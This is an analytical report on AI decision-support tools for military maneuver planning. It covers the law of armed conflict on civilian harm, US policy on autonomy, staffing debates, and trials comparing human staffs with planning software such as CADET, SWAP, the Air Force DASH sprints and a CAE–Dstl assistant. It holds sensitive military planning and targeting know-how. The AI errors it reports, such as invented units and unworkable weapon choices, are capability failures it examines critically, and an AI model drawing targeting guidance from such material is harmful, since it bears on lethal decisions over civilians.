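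Faster and more accurate simulators can reduce uncertainty about the enemy by trying more enemy plans and making fewer mistakes about each, but some uncertainty would remain even with perfect software. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) compares it to a coin flip. A thousand flips can show that a coin is fair, but not how it will land next. An enemy commander can also change his mind.

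Probasco and colleagues conclude that people must still exercise judgement in battle. An intelligence officer cannot predict a random event any more than the tool can, but a commander can decide how much of a plan's score to give up for protection against a surprise. Suppose holding back a battalion lowers the forest plan's score from 64 to 60 if the enemy follows one of the simulated plans. The staff guesses that it would raise the score from 20 to 50 if the enemy does something else. The reserve is then worth keeping if the chance of a surprise is above 4 ÷ (4 + 30), or about 12%. The tool cannot work out that chance from its runs, because every run used an enemy plan from its list. The commander has to estimate it and accept the risk of being wrong.

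### What the law requires of people who plan an attack

The main treaty rules are in Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. They bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so staff officers have duties of their own. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid harm to civilians or at least minimize it. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the attack would break these rules. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts proportionality and feasible precautions as binding on its forces.

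A tool can combine population data with planned artillery fire to estimate how many civilians each plan might kill. However, the law provides no exchange rate between civilian lives and military advantage. A scoring rule that deducts two points for each expected civilian death creates one, and the staff sets it before anyone knows what a particular attack would achieve.

Combining the harm across a plan can also hide the attack that matters most. Suppose 11 of the forest plan's 12 artillery strikes hit empty woodland, and the twelfth hits a command post beside a clinic, where the staff expects 15 civilian deaths. The average is 1.25 deaths per strike, and the commander can't see from it that all the expected deaths come from one strike. Several states, including Britain, measure military advantage over an attack as a whole rather than over its separate parts. Even then, the staff has to know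 about the twelfth strike and what it would contribute to the attack.

Having many plans to choose from may make the duty to take precautions more demanding. Suppose the top plan scores 64 with 12 expected civilian deaths, and the fifth scores 62 with 3. If the standard error of the difference is 3 points, the staff cannot tell from the scores which plan is militarily better. Staff working by hand might never have found the fifth plan, but if they saw it and chose the top plan anyway, they would struggle to explain why they could not feasibly have avoided nine expected deaths. This comparison is possible only if the simulation includes civilians, and many do not.

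Estimating civilian harm is therefore a technical task, but someone must take responsibility for judging whether that harm is excessive. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reported that the technology is not ready to weigh how much civilian harm is acceptable, and that experts think people should never hand that judgement to AI. Better models could overcome only the technical limitation. Lyngaas also found that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no other explicit limits on where armed forces may use AI in the targeting process.

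*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, a 2019 position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), accepts that decision-support tools could help people follow the law of armed conflict and reduce the risk to civilians. It warns that the same tools could also lead to wrong decisions and violations of the law, partly because they can be unpredictable, biased and hard to explain. The ICRC wants the tools to support human decision-makers, not replace them. By that standard, the brigade can use its tool only if officers have a real chance to examine the advice, including enough time to read each plan before they approve it.

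### Where US policy reaches planning tools

The US policy cited most often in this debate is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 revision, pointed out that US policy had never used the phrase "human in the loop", though many people believe the directive requires a human in that role.

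The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover a tool that only proposes and scores maneuver plans. The boundary is less clear for software that combines planning with targeting, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that use autonomy to cue potential targets to an operator or to prioritize them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. That definition would still not cover a tool that only compares maneuver plans.

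The directive may change. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that the framework "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. His examples were mine-hunting and missile defence, not staff work. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update. Two weeks after that deadline, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 version.

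Other parts of the June memorandum apply more directly to planning tools. It requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also ordered a policy on the use of AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for commanding military forces. One clause makes commanders accountable at every level, but it concerns civil liberties and privacy, not whether a battle plan was sound.

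The Pentagon also adopted general AI principles in 2020, which require its personnel to use appropriate judgement and care and remain responsible for how they use AI. A 2021 memo added six tenets on matters such as oversight and monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten officials building AI projects for the Pentagon, some of them meant to improve tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample from more than 300. Still, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets are only a memo and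 not a department instruction, so a planning tool's developers have few firm rules to follow.

International commitments are even looser. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support systems as well as weapons, so it applies to a brigade's planning tool, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it does not specify how much time or information a person needs before approving a plan. In November 2024, President Biden and China's President Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement does not apply to a brigade's choice of route.

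### The dispute over smaller headquarters

If software does more of the planning, a headquarters may need fewer people. Richards and Arrington would cut mainly the officers who produce information and keep those who coordinate it, challenge it and take responsibility for it. They would start with the running estimate, each section's continuously updated assessment of its part of the situation. Collecting data and assembling briefings take many staff hours but require little judgement. With software doing more of this work, the remaining officers would spend more time questioning the analysis.

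They expect this to make a headquarters faster, partly because large staffs spend so much effort on coordination. With n sections, the number of pairs that may need to reconcile their work is

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Eight staff sections form 28 pairs, and adding cyber and space sections raises the total to 45. Giving every section an AI assistant would not reduce that number, which is one reason Richards and Arrington want to change the organisation as well as the software.

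A smaller headquarters is also harder to find because it needs fewer vehicles and sends fewer radio signals, and it can move more quickly. Ukrainian forces have had to hide and move their command posts to survive drones and long-range fire, and US Army planners are already redesigning the Army's command posts with this in mind.

The main objection is that spare people keep a headquarters working when something goes wrong. Suppose the brigade has six staff sections, and each officer has a 10% chance of being wounded, ill or cut off at any given time. Suppose also that a smaller headquarters is less likely to suffer a strike that destroys it:

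| Officers in each section | Strike destroys the headquarters | At least one section has nobody | Either happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 0.06% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.6% | **3.6%** |
| 2 | 2% | 5.9% | 7.7% |

Going from four officers to three makes the headquarters safer, but going from three to two more than doubles the risk. The best size depends on the invented figures, which treat each officer's absence as independent. If everyone in a section travels in one vehicle, a third officer adds much less protection.

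Richards and Arrington warn that officers who lose the habit of planning without machines may be unable to do it when the network fails or the data goes bad. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, similarly argues that too much automation in Pentagon offices would weaken critical thinking and break the chain of human accountability, and that uneven automation would leave teams working at very different speeds. Losing the ability to plan without machines is a greater concern for a field headquarters, which is more likely than a Pentagon office to be shelled or have its network jammed.

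The proposal also depends on a supply of experienced officers. A major who notices that the bridging trucks will arrive late probably learned to do that as a captain, by tracking trucks. If a section goes from one major and four captains to two majors and one captain, the army needs twice as many majors from a quarter as many captains. Simulated exercises might replace some of that experience, but no army has shown that they can replace most of it.

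A small staff that relies on its tool may also be easier to deceive. An enemy can use decoy formations and fake signals to feed the system false information without breaking into the software. A headquarters with too few analysts might then process the false picture very efficiently, as Richards and Arrington put it. They propose that the Pentagon turn one headquarters into a testbed for different staff designs, which makes sense given how little evidence there is on either side. A fair trial would include some days with the network down and some with false data, because a trial without them would miss most of the drawbacks of a small staff.

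### What makes approval real

Critics fear that a smaller, faster staff will leave people formally in charge of decisions they cannot check. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, described this problem in targeting. According to Military Times, she said that AI had shortened decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person who makes the final decision does not necessarily have the time, information or ability to challenge the system. This is one expert's testimony, not a measurement, but a staff can check whether it has the same problem.

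One officer needs 50 minutes to check all five routes in the forest plan, at ten minutes a route. If the tool produces a new plan every 15 minutes, the staff needs four officers doing nothing else to keep up (50 ÷ 15 is about 3.3). A reduced staff with two officers free has only 30 minutes of checking time per plan, so two of the five routes go unchecked. The staff could request plans less often, or have the software mark what has changed and check only that. If two routes have changed, the check takes 20 minutes, though an officer should still confirm that the new routes don't interfere with the old ones.

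Officers also need enough information to find faults in a plan. They should be able to see which enemy plans the tool tried, which units someone removed from a run and which facts are missing from the map. Directive 3000.09 requires weapon systems to use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can understand and audit. An army could demand the same of its planning tools without waiting for the directive to change.

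Checking the forest plan requires knowing how fast heavy vehicles move on a muddy track and which kinds of mistakes the tool tends to make. Different people may have these two kinds of knowledge. When the Air Force tested planning software at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, experienced operators had to catch the hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of the software's options unworkable. A new captain with a good understanding of language models might have missed them.

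Finally, the officer must be free to refuse. A brigade commander has the formal authority to reject any recommendation, but he can hardly use it if the division expects an order in ten minutes and the staff has no other plan. Keeping a second plan ready, even a rough one drawn by hand, makes refusal practical. Officers may also fear overruling the tool because, if they then lose a battalion, they can't cite its score in their defence as they could if they had followed it. Commanders can reduce this imbalance by asking officers for written reasons for accepting major recommendations as well as for rejecting them.

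### Training officers and keeping records

CSET recommends that commanders decide in advance when, where and for what purposes their staffs may use a decision support system, and adjust those limits as conditions and acceptable risk change. The invented brigade might let its tool rank plans for moving supplies, but use it only to look for weaknesses in plans for an attack near a town. CSET also proposes that units appoint a responsible AI officer, similar to a safety officer, to teach others about the tools, keep the record of errors and report incidents to higher authority. Units would share their performance data with data scientists and testers as part of regular certification.

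These officers would need expert support, which is scarce. The Pentagon division that helps manage education on responsible AI received authority to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three posts by February 2026, KJZZ reported. The Government Accountability Office thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest.

Staff colleges have begun to teach officers how AI works. In spring 2026, 130 students at the US Army's Command and General Staff College completed a new 48-hour elective. Nearly two-thirds of them had little or no experience using AI in operations. DVIDS's *Beyond the basic rifleman* reports that students learned how language models process data, then built AI agents for problems in their next units. The college plans to move some of the lessons into its core course and expects the number of graduates with these skills to nearly triple next year. Learning how a model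 works should help officers understand why it fails. But building a useful agent is a different skill from spotting a bad recommendation under pressure, and the article does not mention any practice in spotting bad recommendations.

Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, addresses the problem more directly, proposing simulation-supported planning exercises with compulsory pauses for reflection to counter automation bias and strengthen independent judgement. He is writing about higher headquarters, but a brigade could add the same pause to its own exercises, just before the commander approves a plan. National training may also expand, since the June memorandum gave US agencies until early October to develop and begin an AI curriculum for national security personnel.

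Officers also need practice without the tool. The brigade could switch it off in one exercise out of four and record how long the staff takes to produce a workable plan. If the time rises from six hours to nine over a year, the staff is losing a skill it may need. The staff would get less practice with the software, but captains would gain experience planning without it.

The US National Archives advises agencies to keep records of their AI use and its results if they rely on them in making decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. That would seem to include a recommended maneuver plan. The Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, is stricter. It would require a designated human commander to keep ultimate authority over force involving AI-enabled weapon systems, and the Pentagon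 to keep records of decisions and target selection for later review, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. But like Directive 3000.09, the bill is about weapons, so a tool that only plans maneuvers would probably fall outside it.

For the river crossing, a useful record would fit on one page. It would list the commander who approved the plan, the officers who checked it and how long they had. It would also list the tool's version, the enemy plans it tried, the alternatives the staff rejected, the expected civilian harm and the commander's reason for thinking that harm was not excessive. The software could fill in most of this, but the commander should write the reason himself. If the attack goes wrong, investigators could use the record to tell whether he misjudged the risk, received bad information or never had time to check.

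## Testing whether staff and tool plan better together

The one-page record could not show whether the brigade plans better with its tool than without it. Finding out requires comparing the two. Researchers and armed forces have run several such comparisons since the early 2000s, but each leaves out something a headquarters would need to know.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test compares three groups of plans for the same problems: plans by the staff alone, plans by the tool alone, and plans by the staff using the tool. A tool-alone plan is the tool's top recommendation, sent to the judges before any officer has edited it. Suppose judges would accept 50% of the staff's own plans, 80% of the tool's, and 70% of those the two make together. The joint plans' acceptance rate is 20 percentage points higher than the staff's but 10 points lower than the tool's, probably because the officers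 rejected some good advice. Evaluators would miss that 10-point loss if they left out the tool-alone group.

Losses like this are common. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, and results were better when people had to create something. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI, and to make the result worse when the AI was better. A planning staff both creates plans and chooses between them, so neither kind of task closely matches its work. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's models.

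Teams improve with practice, so half should use the tool first and half should start without it. The judges should not know how each plan was made. Some of the problems should be ones the tool gets wrong, as in the test of Weasel, because otherwise a staff that accepts everything looks as good as one that checks.

A test should also measure speed, viability and outcome separately. Speed is the time from receiving the order to having a plan ready to brief, and outcome is what happens when the plan is run against an enemy. A plan can be viable but achieve nothing, such as one that keeps the whole brigade in its assembly area.

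### CADET and the disguised plans

The test of CADET came closest to this standard on blind judging. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran on their own program in the early 2000s. For each of five brigade attacks from past US Army exercises, they had the commander's sketch of the course of action and the synchronization matrix (a table of what each part of the force does in each period) that a staff had written by hand. CADET produced its own matrix from the same sketch, and a retired Army officer then changed or deleted 2 or 3% of the entries.

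Nine Army and Marine officers, most of them on active duty, graded the plans from 1 to 10, where 5 meant typical quality for the time. They did not know how each plan was made, and no judge saw two plans for the same attack. Kott and colleagues also disguised half of the material by tidying copies of the handwritten plans to look machine-made and adding spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to copies of CADET's.

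CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' 4.4. Ground, Kott and Budd (2016) report in *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* that CADET's plans scored higher in two scenarios, lower in two and the same in one. Kott and colleagues concluded that CADET saved time without reducing quality, but the test was too small to rule out a reduction. Nine judges graded four plans each, giving 36 gradings. If half of those were for CADET's plans, a standard deviation of about 2 gives the difference in averages a standard error of about 0.67. CADET's plans could therefore have been anywhere from 1.5 points worse than the staffs' to 1.1 points better.

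Neat presentation seems to have helped both kinds of plan. The staffs' plans scored 3.9 in their original style and, going by the overall average, about 4.9 after tidying. CADET's scored 4.4 in their own style and about 4.0 with the added mistakes. Each figure rests on only about nine gradings, so chance may explain the pattern. If neatness did help, a test that compared CADET's printouts with handwritten tables would have given CADET some credit for presentation.

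The difference in speed is much larger. Kott and colleagues report that the staffs spent about 16 person-hours on each plan, an estimate from people who had taken part in or watched similar exercises. CADET needed about 0.4 person-hours, most of it for the retired officer's review, which makes it 40 times as fast. That figure excludes the time to enter the sketch, which Kott and colleagues expected to arrive in digital form. If entering it took an hour, CADET would still be about 11 times as fast.

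Nobody tested the plans in combat or in a simulation, so the grades measure what officers thought of them on paper. This may have given CADET an advantage. Ground and colleagues explain that its developers started with a published method for estimating losses and adjusted the equations until the results matched what officers expected. The plans' loss figures would therefore have looked plausible to the judges whether or not they were right.

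CADET's users also had trouble understanding its matrices, although the layout was conventional. Kott and colleagues suspect that a synchronization matrix works well as shorthand for one's own reasoning but poorly as an explanation of someone else's. This is a problem for joint planning because officers can't repair a plan they don't understand. Some judges also strongly disliked the amount of detail and seem to have assumed that staff officers had wasted their time on it.

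In a later trial at Fort Leavenworth, two teams of eight officers worked through a brigade's whole planning process, one by hand and one with CADET and other aids. The team with the aids finished much faster, with plans of comparable quality, and the observers saw no sign that the software made the planning formulaic. But only one team used each method, so the faster team may just have been the better one.

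### What the SWAP trial measured

The Norwegian trial of SWAP had far more teams and a better design. Seehuus and colleagues divided the 52 cadets into 17 groups of about three. About half the groups used SWAP first and the rest planned by hand first, so practice could not favour either method overall. The groups planned a different operation with each method. Every group faced the same kind of enemy, whose plan the researchers had written in advance.

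However, the instructions made it impossible to compare the quality of the plans. The researchers told cadets using SWAP that their main task was to try it and comment on it, even if their briefing suffered. This was sensible because SWAP was a prototype and the cadets had practised with it for only 30 minutes. The trial also tested several hypotheses about how the cadets reasoned, but the 2019 paper leaves that analysis for later and reports only the cadets' opinions, which were generally positive.

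The briefings do show cadets using the simulation to change a plan. One group planned to attack along a main road and found in its simulation that this option would lose the most engineers, so it recommended that the engineers follow a squadron until they reached the minefields. A planning tool should produce specific improvements like this, but nobody tested whether the change would have saved any engineers. The cadets also noted that they could not include artillery or air support in their plans, so their loss figures came from simulated battles without either.

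### Seven-fold, sixteen-fold and four-hundred-fold

The US Air Force has run the best-known recent comparisons in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each sprint, programmers from several companies and from the Air Force spend a week or two building software for one planning function. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, then use the software in a simulated battle. The problems they solve take minutes and mostly concern aircraft, weapons and sensors, so the results apply only indirectly to a brigade planning a river crossing.

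In DASH-1, held in April 2025, the software suggested possible and permissible actions against what battle managers had detected. Their average decision time fell seven-fold when they used it. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, an official Air Force article, adds that the software handled more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Its errors were on a par with human error. On these figures, valid solutions per problem rose by less than half, so much of the increase in valid solutions came from handling more problems.

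The battle managers always worked without the software first, then used it on a similar but not identical scenario, so some of the improvement probably came from practice. Practice alone is unlikely to make people seven times as fast, but having half the teams use the software first would have shown how much it contributed.

DASH-2 followed in July, using software that matched weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran it, said the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was 400 times as fast per plan. The total times differ by a factor of 120. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, put the difference at a factor of 16 in DefenseScoop's *AI tools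 accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). In the same article, a battle manager recalled that the task took about ten minutes without the software.

These figures probably measure different things. A headquarters would care most about how long it takes an officer to get a plan he or she is willing to use. That includes the time spent reading and checking the software's output, which must take longer than eight seconds.

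The accounts of accuracy also differ in tone. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported accuracy on a par with people's, while Claude told reporters in September that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both statements may be true, because people's plans fail too, and matching their accuracy means little if they are often wrong. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor when the weather is cloudy. An officer who doesn't know how that sensor works would probably approve the plan.

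In DASH-2, two of the companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. About 70% of one program's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund predicted that a single correction would raise this above 90%. At 70%, 90 of every 300 solutions would be faulty. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes per problem, about three times as long as people took to write three plans of their own. The programs ranked their solutions, so an officer could look at only the top few. Judging how well that would work requires knowing the share of top-ranked solutions that were valid, but the Air Force has published only overall rates.

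### 97% against 48%

DASH-3, held in September 2025, is the only event in the series with published viability rates for both people and software. Teams from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce complete courses of action, such as moving aircraft to new bases or protecting a disabled ship. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best program's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the people's. The software took less than a minute and people took about 19 minutes.

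Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under heavy time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of how well various missiles and jammers worked, but people forgot or misremembered much of it. The participants normally work with classified systems and data but had to use unclassified substitutes.

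Some of these conditions are realistic. In the first days of a war, a staff would be tired, hurried and inexperienced with its problem, and software that stores every table would be valuable. But the company with the 97% score had also converted all the spreadsheets and written guidance into a form its program could use. A staff might score higher than 48% if someone prepared its reading material as carefully. A fair test would give both sides the prepared material, or count the hours of preparation as part of the software's planning time.

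The comparison also sets the best of seven development teams' software against people in general, so luck may inflate the winner's score, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. If all seven programs had a true rate of 85% viable plans and the judges looked at 30 plans from each, the best of the seven would score about 94% on average. That effect is far too small to explain the 49-point gap, but a headquarters that bought the winning program should expect it to do somewhat worse than 97%.

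DASH-3 did not settle whether the software had stopped making errors like Claude's infrared example. Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes present as fact, but choosing a weapon unsuited to cloud is a different kind of mistake. The test would seldom have revealed such a mistake because it included little weather. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers announced its effects themselves, for instance by declaring an airfield closed.

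Generating courses of action is one of 13 functions in the Air Force's model of battle management, and DefenseScoop reports that the full model of command has 52. Ohlund said none of the programs was ready for operational use. For a planning staff, the most important gap is that the Air Force gave no viability rate for people working with the software. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a good starting point. Without that rate, it is unclear whether teams like hers turned the output into sound plans or spoiled plans that were already sound. Vaccaro and colleagues' findings suggest the second possibility is worth checking, because the best program did so much better than the people.

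### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked software for all three functions in an experiment called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH. Each program passed its results to the next, so one company's list of possible actions could feed another's choice of weapons and a third's course of action. Linked programs are closer to what a staff would use, but errors in one can carry over to the next. If each of three programs were right 90% of the time and none corrected another's mistakes, only 73% of the final plans would be right.

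The main published result is a remark by Captain Adam Sochia, reported in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could finish five or six in that time with the software. By then the team had also practised for a week, and the programmers had spent that week adapting the software to feedback from such teams. The Air Force's researchers saw plan quality rise in the second week, but better software, more practice or both could explain the gain. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, published in July 2026, Ohlund said that early trends showed faster decisions but that the data analysis was still under way.

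Another DASH in July 2026 put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that its lead researcher, Elizabeth Frost, said it had shown that a well-designed team of people and software can free up an operator's mental resources. The Air Force's accounts of the two 2026 events include no viability or error rates, so the DASH-3 figures remain the latest in the series.

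The organisers seem to be moving towards harder tests. The software in the July event measured each trial as it happened, with and without the companies' programs. Ohlund said that future experiments would continue to use game theory and present problems with no perfect answer. Judges will find plans for such problems harder to mark as valid or invalid, and will need another way to compare them.

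### An assistant that took attention away

A British trial measured what happened after people received the advice. CAE, a simulation company, ran it with Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) asked ten CAE employees to protect a secure site in a constructive simulation. The employees could send a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle to investigate and then resolve threats such as intruders, attacks and lost civilians.

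Each participant completed four ten-minute sessions in a balanced order, two with the assistant and two without. Quiet sessions had five threats, one after another, while busy sessions had 14, some at the same time. The assistant used three OpenAI models: o1 wrote an overall plan at the start, o1-mini suggested the next step within about ten seconds of a change, and GPT-4o answered questions.

| | Quiet, no assistant | Quiet, assistant | Busy, no assistant | Busy, assistant |
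|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Time until first investigation | 41 seconds | 48 seconds | 73 seconds | 73 seconds |

In the busy sessions, people with the assistant investigated about nine of the 14 threats, compared with about 12 for people without it. Even with ten people, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. People resolved about six threats with or without the assistant, perhaps because five units could not deal with more in ten minutes. The missed investigations still matter because an unidentified threat might be the armed intruder.

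Eye-tracking gives a likely explanation. People spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text, and in busy sessions their time watching the simulation fell from 386 to 312 seconds. They asked the assistant a question of their own only about once per session. On average, they rated their workload higher with the assistant, but the difference could be due to chance.

Most of the assistant's suggestions looked sensible to the researchers, so bad advice was probably not the main problem. It did list extra armed units that did not exist when someone asked whether any were available. It also had no information about where the units were, which limited its advice on which threat to deal with first. People did no better with its help, even though it received the list of threats at the start and so had more information about the future than any real adviser would.

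The trial provides little evidence about trained staffs. None of the ten people had military experience, and the right response to most threats was to send a suitable unit and leave it there, which people could manage without advice. OpenAI released all three models in 2024, and newer ones would probably invent less and answer faster, but a better model alone would not stop people from looking away from the map to read. A brigade staff that plans for two hours has more time to read than a guard with 14 alarms, so the problem is likely to be worst when a staff has to change its plan during a battle.

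### Speed, viability and outcome

The main published results look like this when each measure has its own column:

| Test | Speed | Viability or quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADET | 0.4 against 16 person-hours | Grades of 4.2 against 4.4 | Not measured |
| SWAP | Same time limit for both | Opinions only | Not measured |
| DASH-1 | Seven times as fast | Errors on a par with people's | Not measured |
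| DASH-2 | 8 seconds against 16 minutes | Accuracy on a par with people's | Not measured |
| DASH-3 | Under 1 minute against 19 | 97% against 48% | Not measured |
| CAE and Dstl | No clear difference | Not measured | 41% against 42% of threats resolved |

There is strong evidence for speed, mixed evidence for viability, and the least evidence for outcome. The CAE and Dstl trial measured outcome with untrained people and found no gain, and COA-GPT's scores came from a commercial game.

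A commander needs only one good plan. If each of a staff's three plans has a 48% chance of being viable, and the chances are independent, there is an 86% chance that at least one is viable (1 − 0.52³ ≈ 0.86). A staff that can recognise its viable plan therefore has a much better than 48% chance of having one it can use. In practice, one team's plans tend to share the same mistakes, so the chance would be lower than 86%. The tool's higher viability rate helps most when a staff cannot tell its good plans from its bad ones, but such a staff is also the least able to notice when the tool is wrong.

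### A test that a headquarters could run

The invented brigade could run a useful test in about a week. It would need 24 officers, some borrowed from its battalions, in six teams of four. Each team would plan the same 12 brigade operations over three days, with two hours for each, and would use the tool for half of them. The organisers would assign the tool so that three teams had it for each operation, giving 36 plans made with the tool and 36 without. Adding the tool's unedited top plan for each operation would bring the total to 84.

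All teams would receive the same prepared data. The clock would start when the order arrived and stop when the team was ready to brief, so the measured time would include typing the mission into the tool and checking the results. The teams should practise with the tool for at least a day beforehand, or the test will mainly measure how quickly they learn it.

In three of the 12 problems, the tool would get something important wrong, such as a bridge's weight limit or the enemy's plan. The officers' papers must include the correct information, for example in an engineer's report attached to the order, so that catching the error depends on careful reading rather than luck.

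A clerk would then put all 84 plans into one format, with the same headings and level of detail. Three experienced officers from another brigade would judge the plans without knowing how each was produced, and two of the three would see each plan. At 20 minutes a plan, this comes to 56 hours of judging, or about 19 hours per officer. Each judge would first decide whether a plan was viable and then grade it. If the judges often disagreed about viability, the brigade would know that its main measure was unreliable before drawing any conclusions.

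The brigade would measure outcomes by running every plan in a different simulator from the tool's, since the tool has already searched for plans that score well in its own. Intelligence officers who had not seen the tool's list would choose the enemy's moves. At OpSim's speed, running each of the 84 plans 288 times would take less than five minutes. The brigade could also pick six plans at random and play them out by hand against a human opponent to see whether the simulator had missed anything obvious.

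The test would detect only large differences in viability. Suppose 50% of plans made without the tool are viable and 70% of plans made with it are. With 36 plans of each kind, the difference would have a standard error of about 11 points, so the 20-point gain could easily look like chance. For an 80% probability of detecting it, the test would need about 90 plans of each kind, so three brigades would have to run it and pool their results. Even that estimate is slightly optimistic, because plans by the same team resemble each other. A brigade that finds no significant difference on its own should not report that the tool is as good as its staff.

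The organisers should report the three faulty problems separately. Suppose the pooled results are:

| Share of plans that are viable | Without tool | With tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | 55% | 75% |
| Tool is wrong | 50% | 25% |

An overall average of these figures would mean little, because the organisers decided that the tool would be wrong in a quarter of the problems. In the table, the share of viable plans rises by 20 points when the tool is right and falls by 25 when it is wrong. The tool therefore raises the share overall as long as it is wrong less than 20 ÷ (20 + 25), or about 44%, of the time. The brigade can compare that limit with the tool's error rate in exercises, and be more cautious on ground or against an enemy for which it has few results.

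Before anyone sees the results, the commander should write down what would count as success. For example, he might accept the tool for urgent planning if it halved planning time without lowering the share of viable plans, but also require better outcomes before using it for a deliberate attack. Otherwise, he could easily decide afterward that whichever measure had improved was the one that mattered.

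The brigade could not repeat the whole test after every software update. It could, however, keep four problems in reserve and have two teams work through them in a day, one with the tool and one without. Eight plans would be too few to measure a small change in quality, but they might reveal that the new version had lost the bridge weights.
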